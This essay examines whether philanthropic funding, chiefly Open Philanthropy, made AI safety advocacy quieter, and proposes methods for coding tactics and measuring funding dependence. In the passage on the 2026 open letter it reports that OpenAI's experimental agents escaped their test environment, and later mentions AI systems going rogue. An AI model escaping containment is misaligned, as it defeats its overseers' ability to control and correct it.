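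Others told her that even AI professors were nearly impossible to convince, let alone the public, or that regulators understood too little to help. She also suspected less respectable motives, including discomfort with conflict, the association of "slowing down AI" with sabotage or terrorism, and some people's hope that advanced AI would arrive in time to lengthen their own lives.

Grace disputes most of these reasons, and her answer about the race shows how much that argument depends on its assumptions. In one of her models, two sides each choose whether to build a dangerous AI. A side that builds uses up one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose ten units. If there is no catastrophe and only one side has built, that side takes ten units from the other. When its rival builds, a side loses ten units on average if it holds back, but only six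 if it builds too. When its rival holds back, a side loses nothing if it also holds back, but one unit on average if it builds. So each side does best by copying the other. If the risk of catastrophe were low enough, both would always race, and if it were high enough, neither would.

Grace's lists do not include fear of losing a grant. This favors the view that caution came from the community's own beliefs, since people who had held back because of money had an obvious chance to say so. They may not have wanted to, or may not have noticed the influence of money. Grace also published a long argument for slowing AI down even though AI Impacts had received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2016 and 2018.

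Grace's essay is much less useful for showing when the reasons arose. She published it in December 2022, seven years after the first grant, and describes conversations "over the years" without dating each objection. The worry about a race surfaced at least once earlier, at the 2013 meeting, when Muehlhauser raised the possibility that knowledge of how to build safe AI would help someone build the dangerous kind, so the work might need secrecy. That was a reason to withhold certain research rather than to avoid public campaigns. The wish to stay on good terms with AI researchers could be just as old, but the essay does not establish that.

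### Protest elsewhere in AI

Some people who worked on AI were willing to be confrontational. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveys activism by researchers, engineers, students and campaigners between 2013 and 2019. An international campaign to ban autonomous weapons began in 2013, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed a 2015 open letter on the subject. In 2018, fifty researchers boycotted a South Korean university over its links to an arms company, and the university soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

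Activism about safety was milder than the boycotts and workplace protests in Belfield's survey, which were about weapons, censorship and working conditions. For safety, he lists a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, a call for safe and beneficial AI in an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed, a set of principles from a second conference in 2017, and many new research centers. He defines activism broadly enough to include private talks with officials.

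Beliefs could explain the difference. Opponents of Project Maven had a clear demand and an employer who could grant it. Many people worried about superintelligence thought the central problem was technical and unsolved, and in 2018 there was no particular system they wanted a company to switch off. But most of the Maven protesters were also employees with scarce skills, and they did not need grants to organize. Belfield attributes much of their success to the bargaining power those skills gave them. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of funding.

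Open Philanthropy's early AI grants show that it was willing to fund at least one group that worked in public. The Future of Life Institute had already organized several of the open letters when it received its first AI grant from Open Philanthropy. That grant paid for research. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* describes how the funder also supported the institute's general work the following year, despite some reservations about its plans.

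### Standards of evidence or "polite company"

They also disagree about a related question, how strongly to state the danger. Yudkowsky says that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Effective altruists tend to say that the outcome is hard to predict but the chance of catastrophe is worryingly high. Yudkowsky seems to think this milder wording has a lot to do with what people feel able to say "in polite company".

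Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, disagreed in a post he described as his personal view. He wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had told him that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or be severely disempowered. He became more agnostic once he gave weight to historical comparisons and other people's opinions. He thought his difference with Yudkowsky came less from social effects on their speech than from disagreement about how confident anyone can be about technologies nobody yet understands. He also wanted people with Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly and repeatedly, and he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years.

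People other than funders have also objected to Yudkowsky's certainty. *The title is reasonable* is a 2025 post about the title of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a comment on the post, the safety researcher Neel Nanda called Yudkowsky and his co-author unreasonably overconfident.

Muehlhauser is describing his own motives, and he worked for the funder under suspicion. He may also have mistaken effective social pressure for good judgment. But he dates his view to 2010, years before he took the job, which is some evidence that the job didn't cause it. One commenter on his post reported pressure in the opposite direction, saying that effective altruists who doubted the danger pretended to take it seriously. Another pointed out that both could be true if doubters soften their views inside the movement and believers soften theirs outside it.

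Standards of evidence explain cautious wording better than they explain quiet tactics. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% could march for a halt to AI development without exaggerating that risk. Choosing private briefings instead requires a further belief, such as that marches backfire.

### Did the funder's beliefs control the money?

Even if the community was cautious first, a funder who shared its views could have made those views much harder to change. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) made an accusation of this kind and asked people to refute it. He claimed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford in particular, had overestimated how long advanced AI would take to arrive and underestimated the chance of disaster. He said that these mistaken beliefs had controlled funding and that the people who held them had promoted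 them at the expense of better ones.

Yudkowsky gave two examples. By his account, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated in a 2020 report that the median date for human-level AI was about 30 years away. Joe Carlsmith, in another analysis, estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the organization's view and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based roughly on them. He said changing his mind would take evidence from before ChatGPT's release that people with shorter timelines or gloomier forecasts had controlled substantial funding, not merely that their arguments had been tolerated.

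Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, answered the part about Oxford with figures from 2017, when he had asked a group of staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to plot when they expected human-level AI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The typical answer was therefore 2034, which was 17 years away. Ord concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford. Another participant remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy expecting AI within 10 to 20 years. A third had seen the reports as "earnest attempts" to reason in public, and thought it only a minor complication that their authors worked for a big funder. Someone also pointed out that Cotra had forecast "transformative AI", under a specific definition, and that her date might still prove about right.

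These replies considerably weaken the claim about what people at Oxford believed. They weaken the claim about money less, because none of them cites a large grant based on a gloomier forecast. Ord's own estimate of the risk from AI, 10%, was also within the range that Yudkowsky considered too low. But Yudkowsky's evidence that the reports governed grants is his memory of private conversations.

His accusation is also about forecasts, not tactics. The two may be connected, since a person who expects AI in 2050 has less reason to organize a protest today. But MIRI had much gloomier forecasts than Open Philanthropy and did not run a mass campaign in those years either. It turned toward policy and public opinion in 2023, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ties the change partly to how ChatGPT had widened the debate.

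Yudkowsky agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff were earnest, but he thought they had drifted toward opinions that appealed to "our funders and friends". If he was right, Open Philanthropy was under the kind of pressure that the channeling hypothesis attributes to grantees.

### How money could keep an old norm alive

The community's caution could have predated Open Philanthropy's funding and still have survived because of it. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote about the unilateralist's curse before Open Philanthropy funded its work on AI, but Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes some to the institute in 2017, 2018 and 2020. The list also includes 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, and scholarships for people entering the field. Newcomers may have learned the founders' caution in programs that Open Philanthropy paid for, without anyone needing to insist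 on it.

A funder can also turn a common doubt into a rule for distributing money. In 2020 Open Philanthropy explained that it often did not know whether achieving a policy goal would help or harm. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Grace later heard a similar worry about a race from others. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. On average it is worth 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average value falls to 20, which may not be enough to win approval. When the field's largest funder reasons this way, it affects which groups can hire staff, while a blogger would affect only their readers.

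Grace's experience suggests that beliefs alone may not have sustained the norm. When she argued about slowing AI down in person, people tended to move toward her view, which would be surprising if they had already thought the question through. She agreed that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic and said that the taboo itself needed explaining. Funding and friendship with AI researchers are both possible explanations.

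In the wider debate over Open Philanthropy's influence, one participant who was active in the field in 2022 doubted that the funder had controlled what people believed about timelines. Another replied that a powerful funder can get conformity on a subject without punishing dissent on it, just as people will compliment a dictator's clothes without being told to. That is possible, and people have alleged pressure on particular organizations, but the explanation is hard to test because it predicts conformity whether or not anyone can point to a threat.

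### Norms before the money and norms after it

On this account, the community's early norms influenced both funding and tactics. Cautious people were more likely to attract grants and also more likely to choose quiet work. Early norms are then a confounder, because they would make funding and quiet tactics go together even if funding had no effect on tactics.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups have cautious founders and 100 have bold ones. A funder supports 80 of the cautious groups and 20 of the bold ones. Whether funded or not, 10% of cautious groups and 60% of bold groups run public campaigns. As a result, 20 of the 100 funded groups campaign, compared with 50 of the 100 unfunded ones. This gap of 30 percentage points comes from which groups the funder chose, not from money changing their conduct, and it disappears when funded and unfunded groups with the same kind of founder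 are compared. The funder could still change the movement as a whole by helping cautious groups grow, which would be a selection effect.

Later norms belong in the diagram between funding and tactics, with an arrow from funding to later norms and another from later norms to tactics. Grants pay for the courses, conferences and colleagues that teach caution, and people who have learned caution campaign less. Later norms are therefore a mediator, a step through which funding affects tactics.

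In another example, a lottery gives grants to half of 200 bold groups. Two years later, half of the funded groups have become cautious and none of the others have. With the same campaigning rates as before, 35 of the 100 funded groups campaign, compared with 60 of the 100 unfunded groups, so the grants have reduced campaigning by 25 percentage points. But if a researcher measures norms only at this stage and compares funded and unfunded groups that are still bold, their campaigning rates are identical and the grants appear to have had no effect. Adjusting for norms therefore hides a real effect here, although it removed a false one in the first example.

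The norms to adjust for are therefore the ones people held before they had a grant or a reason to hope for one. For MIRI, documents from 2012 and 2013 come close to recording these norms. If someone entered the field in 2021 through a fellowship that Open Philanthropy paid for, the funding may have partly shaped even the opinions they held on the day they founded a group.

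## The case that philanthropic money strengthened public advocacy

Some people think the money strengthened public advocacy for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff say it supports a wide range of groups, including some that want laws the AI companies oppose. Hostile critics say a few donors manufactured the public's fear of AI. Neither group is neutral about the funder, so their claims need independent evidence.

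### Open Philanthropy's account of its own policy

In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum to correct what he saw as misconceptions about his team's grants. He wrote that grantees often disagree with Open Philanthropy and with one another, sometimes advocating nearly opposite policies, and that they regularly propose rules that almost all the leading AI companies seem to oppose. He said that several grantees criticized those companies in public, but that this happened too rarely.

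He also thought outsiders read too much into Open Philanthropy's rejections. It often turns down work it considers good because another funder is a better fit, and some groups prefer money from a source without ties to AI companies. By his account, the organization had helped direct tens of millions of dollars in the past year from donors other than Good Ventures to work on catastrophic risks.

One commenter doubted that this made up for much. They guessed that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that most projects Good Ventures would not fund got no funding. Muehlhauser denied the 95% figure, especially for his own team. He had acknowledged that other funders decline most of his organization's recommendations, but said that the recommended groups often eventually find funding.

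Suppose, with invented numbers, that five funders each accept a fifth of the groups recommended to them. If they decide independently, about two thirds of the groups get at least one grant (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). If they all rely on the same opinions, as some of the funders that rejected the Center for AI Policy may have done, the proportion could be as low as one fifth.

Disagreement among grantees is weak evidence of public advocacy, because two think tanks can recommend opposite laws in private briefings. Muehlhauser wrote in the same statement that most of Open Philanthropy's AI money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge rather than advocating specific measures. That spending fits the channeling hypothesis at least as well as it fits his defense.

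When he later called for loud warnings, he added a similar qualification. He credited quiet work with most of the progress so far, and he thought public argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and its failures had caused few deaths. A funder with these views could sincerely welcome public campaigns and still spend little on them.

Watney, Coefficient Giving's new head of public policy, also emphasizes institutions, arguing in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the most useful step is to build up bodies inside and outside government that can adapt to new information and keep mistakes fixable.

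### Fellows in Congress

Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* documents how Open Philanthropy paid for a large amount of influence. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows and had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

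Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the critics in the article, feared that the network would distract Congress from present problems such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing rules would protect established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had ties.

An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that such rules would burden the largest companies most. Horizon's director said the program did not pursue particular policies or select applicants for their belief in long-term risks. But according to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, the program would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks and would also value ideological diversity.

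Even if the critics were right about the fellows' influence, placing staff in government is an inside tactic. The strongest demand in the article was also made privately. In April 2023 a researcher at the think tank RAND circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND's spokesman said the plan was not yet final.

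One grant in the article is more relevant to public advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, and the center published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. The grant may have helped the center organize the statement, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

### The claim that donors manufactured alarm

In November 2025 David Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for the donors and groups he blamed for public distrust of AI. Fortune reported that his evidence was an earlier version of Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map, which covered hundreds of groups and showed Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

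Sacks's map is not enough to support her conclusion, which also requires that the groups spent the money on persuading the public and that people are more worried than they would have been otherwise. Her total of more than $1 billion includes money for studying the risk as well as reducing it, so a grant for a technical paper counts the same as one for an advertising campaign.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* (2026) uses an even broader total. It puts the donors' past giving at $5.9 billion and combines $3.9 billion of Coefficient Giving's grants with political gifts from donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings. But Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of public health and animal welfare, as Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* notes, and a gift to a Democratic candidate may have nothing to do with AI. When the New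 York Post repeated the figures as evidence of spending by "doomers", Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called this deceptive.

The companies' allies have a related complaint. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a flood of accessible content about AI disaster, and reported that super PACs with money from the industry accused the safety community of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates.)

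Wang (2026) makes the most specific allegation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. It concerns events after July 21, 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environment. A week later, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter.

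Wang documents careers, donations and grants that connect these nonprofits to effective altruism. One of Guidelight's leaders is a former director at Longview Philanthropy and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Wang infers from such links that there was a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown.

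The links do not establish premeditation, which would require a plan from before July 21. People who already shared a worry could organize a letter within a week without one. The signers also had salaries and did not need grants to sign. Still, a public call for a slowdown is an outside tactic, and a group with philanthropic support helped organize this one. Wang's evidence is therefore much better support for the modest claim that grants can strengthen public advocacy than for the claim of a plot.

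Election advertising also counts against the idea that donors created the alarm. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Only two of their advertisements mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Campaigns usually test a message on voters before spending heavily on it, so they probably found that voters already cared about the issue.

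Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, and a poll cannot show where voters got their opinions. But the advertisements mostly linked the companies and their data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and less often warned about AI itself. If philanthropists had manufactured the backlash by spreading fear of extinction, that fear would probably be more prominent in it.

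### AI safety money in the 2026 elections

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October 2026. Two days later, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put spending by Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC network, at $28.4 million. The network had started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others.

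*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favors regulation, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, who lost. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety in California. Guardrails Alliance, a group that tech workers support, had spent $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates, and a newer group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

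In a count made after the election, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $44.4 million for pro-regulation super PACs and $27.9 million for the industry's. The first figure is lower than Curi's because it excludes individuals' direct gifts to campaigns. Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together or both opposed ten candidates in the general election. All ten lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

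Gage also classifies these two groups as populists, who object more to who controls AI than to the technology, and not as AI safety groups. Hashim and Irwin count both as safety groups. Under Gage's classification, part of the $44.4 million did not come from the AI safety movement.

### Foundations or individuals?

The channeling hypothesis concerns foundations steering their grantees, so only foundation money bears directly on it, not donations that researchers make to candidates from their salaries. American tax law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates, though wealthy donors can give through other legal entities.

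The publicly named donors are mostly individuals, companies and unions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network, and some Anthropic researchers gave to the network's PACs. Gage lists two teachers' organizations and employees of AI companies as backers of Guardrails Alliance. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed another group. Curi names researchers at OpenAI and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research among the donors, but mentions Coefficient Giving only as a longtime funder of AI safety groups. Staff at AI companies, especially Anthropic, also gave directly to campaigns on an unusual scale, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

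Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, makes an exact division impossible. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and by Gage's count Anthropic's gifts later reached $40 million. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for elections.

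Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that the group passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs. Some of this could have come from the same donors who finance the foundations, but foundations supplied none of the election money whose source is public.

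The surge is therefore poor evidence that foundations strengthened public advocacy. It does show that individuals were willing to fund public politics with their own money. That would be expected if foundations had been holding the field back, but the donors had other reasons too. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in effective altruism, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money, because he feared it would frighten politicians into silence. Hashim and Irwin also point to a public backlash after several incidents in which AI systems went rogue.

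### Amount versus share

Money can expand public advocacy and still moderate a movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a movement spends $10 million a year, $2 million of it on outside tactics. After several years of grants, it spends $100 million a year, $10 million of it on outside tactics. Spending on outside tactics has grown fivefold, but its share of the total has fallen from 20% to 10%. Spending on inside tactics has grown more than elevenfold, from $8 million to $90 million.

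The amount of public advocacy rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than advocacy's share of it falls. Here the total grew tenfold and the share halved, so the amount of advocacy grew fivefold. Someone counting campaigns will therefore see a much louder movement, even though the typical organization has become quieter.

Neither comparison shows what the grants caused, because the movement would also have changed without them. The table gives three invented examples of how the later year might have looked without grants.

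| | Total spending | Outside spending | Outside share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the grants | $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| Without them, version A | $20 million | $6 million | 30% |
| Without them, version B | $30 million | $15 million | 50% |
| Without them, version C | $20 million | $1 million | 5% |

In version A, the grants added $4 million of outside spending but cut its share by two thirds, so Muehlhauser's defense and the channeling hypothesis would both be partly right. In version B, they reduced the amount and the share, perhaps because they drew campaigners into research jobs. In version C, they raised both, so the channeling hypothesis would be wrong about the mix of tactics.

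Whether the amount of advocacy funding or its share of total funding matters more depends on how advocacy works. If a campaign needs a certain number of organizers to reach voters, the amount matters, and the movement can also employ a large research staff without weakening the campaign. If legislators judge a movement by the groups they hear from most often, the share may matter more, because they can easily dismiss a few campaigners who demand a halt as unrepresentative. The $44.4 million in 2026 election spending was a large amount for AI politics, but it was less than 5% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

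## How to measure tactics, funding dependence and moderation

Social scientists have measured funding and tactics in several other movements, and researchers could use the same methods to study AI safety groups. Most of these methods are better at detecting a correlation between funding and moderate tactics than at explaining it.

### What studies of other movements found

Jenkins and colleagues matched foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 with an inventory of the environmental groups that operated in the United States in that period. The inventory let them compare the groups that foundations funded with those they did not fund. The favored groups tended to avoid protest, to be older, to be based in the northeast and to describe environmental problems in conventional terms. More than half of all the grants went to the top 20 recipients.

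The pattern would look the same whether foundations chose groups that already avoided protest or groups gave up protest to win grants. Age could also explain part of the pattern if older groups protest less and have more practice applying for grants.

To study organizations from the inside, Clément spent several years on archival research into a network of 19 human rights groups and interviewed former members. He also used lists of grants from more than 30 years of Canadian government budgets. He concluded that government money had a channeling effect comparable to that of private money. Researchers can learn from minutes and interviews why a group changed course, but not what the same group would have done without the money.

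Funding can also go together with more outside activity. Cameron, Dicks and Swiss (2025) studied Canadian charities' reported spending on "political activities" between 2003 and 2017, a category that included public calls to action, in *Biting the Hand that Feeds You?*. Charities with federal funding were more likely to report such activities than charities without it, though only up to a point, and the pattern varied with the charity's size. One possible reason is that paid staff allow a charity to do more of everything. A study of AI safety groups should therefore record what share of a group's income comes from a funder, not just whether the group has a grant.

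The most convincing design comes from research on companies. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined public comments on proposed federal regulations and gifts to nonprofits from the foundations of large American corporations. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that a company had also commented on if the company's foundation had given to it in the preceding year. They compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself at other times, so lasting shared interests cannot explain the result. The company's and the nonprofit's comments were also most similar in wording in the year after a gift.

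Even so, two explanations remained. Nonprofits may have changed their comments in return for money, or companies may have given to nonprofits just when the two happened to agree. Bertrand and colleagues thought the second would require remarkably precise targeting, because the pattern held within narrow sets of issues, but they did not rule it out. In terms of the channeling hypothesis, the first is a within-group effect and the second is a selection effect.

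This design would need some adaptation for AI safety. When a company comments on a regulation, a researcher can compare a grantee's text with the company's comment. Philanthropic funders seldom comment on regulations, so the researcher would have to use their strategy documents or staff members' essays instead. Those are poor substitutes because they may contain little about the particular law or company that a grantee is discussing.

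### Coding what a group does

A group's outside-tactic share is the fraction of its activity that consists of outside tactics, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A researcher can calculate it from statements, events or spending, and the results may differ. For example, a group might publish 50 statements in a year, ten of which criticize a named company or demand a halt. It might also hold 20 events, one of them a protest, and spend $100,000 of its $2 million budget on campaigns. Its outside-tactic share would be 0.20 by statements but 0.05 by events or spending. An average would hide this difference, so it is better to report the three shares separately.

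One workable rule for coding borderline cases is to count a public statement as an outside tactic if it asks the public to act, criticizes a named company, or demands a law or a halt. This rule would include the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter but not the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Because other rules are defensible, researchers should recalculate the results with the borderline cases reclassified.

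Vague definitions have caused problems in other fields. Ramirez, Baptista and colleagues reported in *The Foundation Review* that none of the 14 foundations they interviewed had a formal definition of a grassroots environmental justice group. They thought differences in terminology might explain some of the disagreement about how much money such groups received.

*When Did They Protest?* (Koubek, 2018) provides a tested scheme for coding tactics. Koubek used it to study whether European Union money had changed the tactics of Czech organizations that work for the Roma. He collected 216 political claims made in 1992, 1997, 2002, 2007 and 2012 from two daily newspapers, one right-wing and one left-wing. He sorted the actions behind the claims into 17 types and grouped these as protest, public persuasion, lobbying and other.

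The newspapers recorded only one protest by a Romani organization in the five years, a demonstration in 1992. European money could hardly have reduced protest by groups that almost never protested. An AI safety laboratory whose outside share was zero before its first grant would present the same problem. The grant might still prevent the laboratory from taking up public campaigning later, but comparing its conduct before and after the grant would show no change.

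Koubek did find a change in language. He also coded Romani and pro-Romani periodicals, where "socially excluded" rose from less than 3% of the terms activists used for the Roma in 1992 to almost 40% in 2007. Grant programs used the same term for their beneficiaries. But Czech integration policy was moving toward the idea of social exclusion in the same years, so activists may have picked up the term from the wider debate as well as from grant forms.

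For AI safety, then, coders should score the strength of demands separately from the kind of action. A simple scale might look like this:

| Score | Strongest demand | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | A technical paper |
| 1 | More attention to the risk | The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement |
| 2 | Voluntary standards or more public money | A larger budget for the agency that writes voluntary standards |
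| 3 | Binding audits or permits | The Center for AI Policy's bills |
| 4 | A pause or a ban | The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter |

This scale is coarse. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 and 2025 bills both score 3, although the second was milder. A finer scale would capture the difference, but coders would disagree more often about how to score a document.

The scores also show only rank order, so averaging them can mislead. Koubek numbered his 17 types of action from mild to extreme and averaged the numbers for each year. A petition was 10, a peaceful demonstration 15 and a violent attack 17. The average therefore treats the step from a petition to a peaceful demonstration as more than twice as large as the step from a peaceful demonstration to a violent attack. Reporting the share of a group's statements that score 3 or more is safer.

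Coders should not know who funds the group whose documents they read. A coder who believes that Coefficient Giving makes its grantees more moderate may read an ambiguous press release from one of them as timid. Some existing grant data lack this protection. *Dollars and Dissent* (Naimark-Rowse 2022) reports that 3% of foundations' human rights funding from 2011 to 2015 supported grassroots organizing, while 31% supported advocacy. The two organizations that labeled the grants used profiles of the grantmaker and the recipient, along with details of the grant, so a funder's reputation could have influenced the labels.

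Removing names, logos and acknowledgments from documents helps hide which group wrote them, but the field is small and an informed coder will recognize many groups anyway. Researchers can ask coders to guess each group's main funder and check whether the guesses are more accurate than chance. Coders from outside the field would probably recognize fewer groups.

Two people should code each item independently, and researchers should correct the coders' rate of agreement for chance. If each coder labels 90% of actions as inside tactics, they will agree 82% of the time even if they label at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on 90% of items is therefore only 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, since (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. This statistic, Cohen's kappa, is especially useful when most actions fall into one category.

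### Funding dependence and concentration

A group's funding dependence is the amount it receives from its largest funder divided by its total income. This is easy to miscalculate when grants last several years. For example, a group might receive $500,000 a year from small donors and win a $3 million grant to cover three years. If its accounts record the whole grant in the first year, its dependence appears to be 86% in that year and zero in the next two. Spreading the grant evenly gives 67% in all three years, which is much closer to the group's actual position.

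Measures of funding dependence leave out groups that are still hoping for a first grant, so researchers should record applications as well as grants, if groups or funders will disclose them.

Concentration describes the field as a whole. A standard measure is the sum of the funders' squared shares. If three funders supply 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the money, concentration is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. It would be 1 with a single funder and 0.1 with ten equal funders. Squaring gives large funders more weight, so the measure rises quickly when one funder dominates.

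The result depends on who counts as a separate funder. If one of the two smaller funders only passes on money from the largest, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2, and concentration is 0.68. Researchers should calculate concentration once by the organization that chooses the grants and once by the original source of the money. The first figure is more relevant to studying the influence of a program officer's preferences, and the second to studying the influence of a donor's.

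### Where the data come from, and what they leave out

The main sources are funders' own grant databases, American tax returns and lobbying records. *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), a study of American groups that oppose action on climate change, combined tax data on the groups' total annual income with a database of foundation grants. Dividing a group's grants by its income gives its funding dependence.

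Private foundations list their grants on tax form 990-PF. Most other charities file a Form 990, which reports income, spending and, on a separate schedule, lobbying costs. The public version usually omits donors' names. Very small groups, with receipts normally of $50,000 or less, can file an electronic notice without accounts. Some new groups operate under a "fiscal sponsor", an established charity that receives money on their behalf, so their finances are part of the sponsor's return. A single grant or refusal is likely to matter most to these small or new groups.

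Anonymous giving can leave a much larger gap. *Obstructing action* (2021), a summary by the Climate Social Science Network, reports that 74% of contributions between 2003 and 2018 to American groups that obstruct climate action came from unidentified sources. Researchers can account for unidentified money by reporting dependence as a range. If a group gets 40% of its income from its largest known funder and 30% from unknown sources, its dependence on that funder is between 40% and 70%. If the unknown share were 74%, the range would usually be too wide to be useful.

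Tax categories do not identify campaigning groups reliably either. Rathjen (2023) points out in *Elites' Influence on Global Progressive Change* that the standard American classification gives each nonprofit a single code. An organization that does both research and protest therefore appears under only one heading.

Federal lobbying reports list the client, the payment, the topic and the agency or chamber of Congress that the lobbyist contacted. Bertrand and colleagues note that the reports don't have to describe what the lobbyist said. A report therefore cannot show whether a group asked for a larger research budget or a ban. Comments on proposed regulations are more useful because agencies publish the full text, but they cover only the groups that chose to comment. Grant databases list successful applications but not rejected ones.

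### Splitting a change into parts

A field's budget-weighted average outside share is the sum of each group's outside share multiplied by its portion of the field's total spending. The average can fall because groups change their tactics, money moves between groups, or groups open and close.

A hypothetical field has three groups. Group A has 0.5 of the field's budget and an outside share of 0.2, group B has 0.3 of the budget and an outside share of 0.4, and group C has 0.2 of the budget and an outside share of 0.9. The budget-weighted average is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.40. Then C closes, A grows to 0.7 of the budget, and B keeps 0.3 of the budget but lowers its outside share to 0.3. The new average is 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23, a fall of 0.17.

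In the table, w is a group's portion of the budget, x is its outside share and X is the field's starting average. A prime (′) marks the later value.

| Part | Formula for each group | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within surviving groups | w′ × (x′ − x) | B: 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.03 |
| Reallocation among survivors | (w′ − w) × (x − X) | A: 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.04 |
| Entry of new groups | w′ × (x′ − X) | None: 0 |
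| Exit of closed groups | −w × (x − X) | C: −0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = −0.10 |

The last three formulas compare each group with the starting average because a group's growth, entry or exit affects the field's average only if the group is more or less confrontational than the field. If A had started with an outside share of 0.6, the field's starting average would also have been 0.6, and A's growth would have contributed nothing to reallocation.

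If a new group, D, had entered with 0.1 of the budget and an outside share of 0.1, and A had grown only to 0.6, the final average would have been 0.22. Entry would then account for 0.03 of the fall and reallocation for 0.02, and the other two parts would stay the same.

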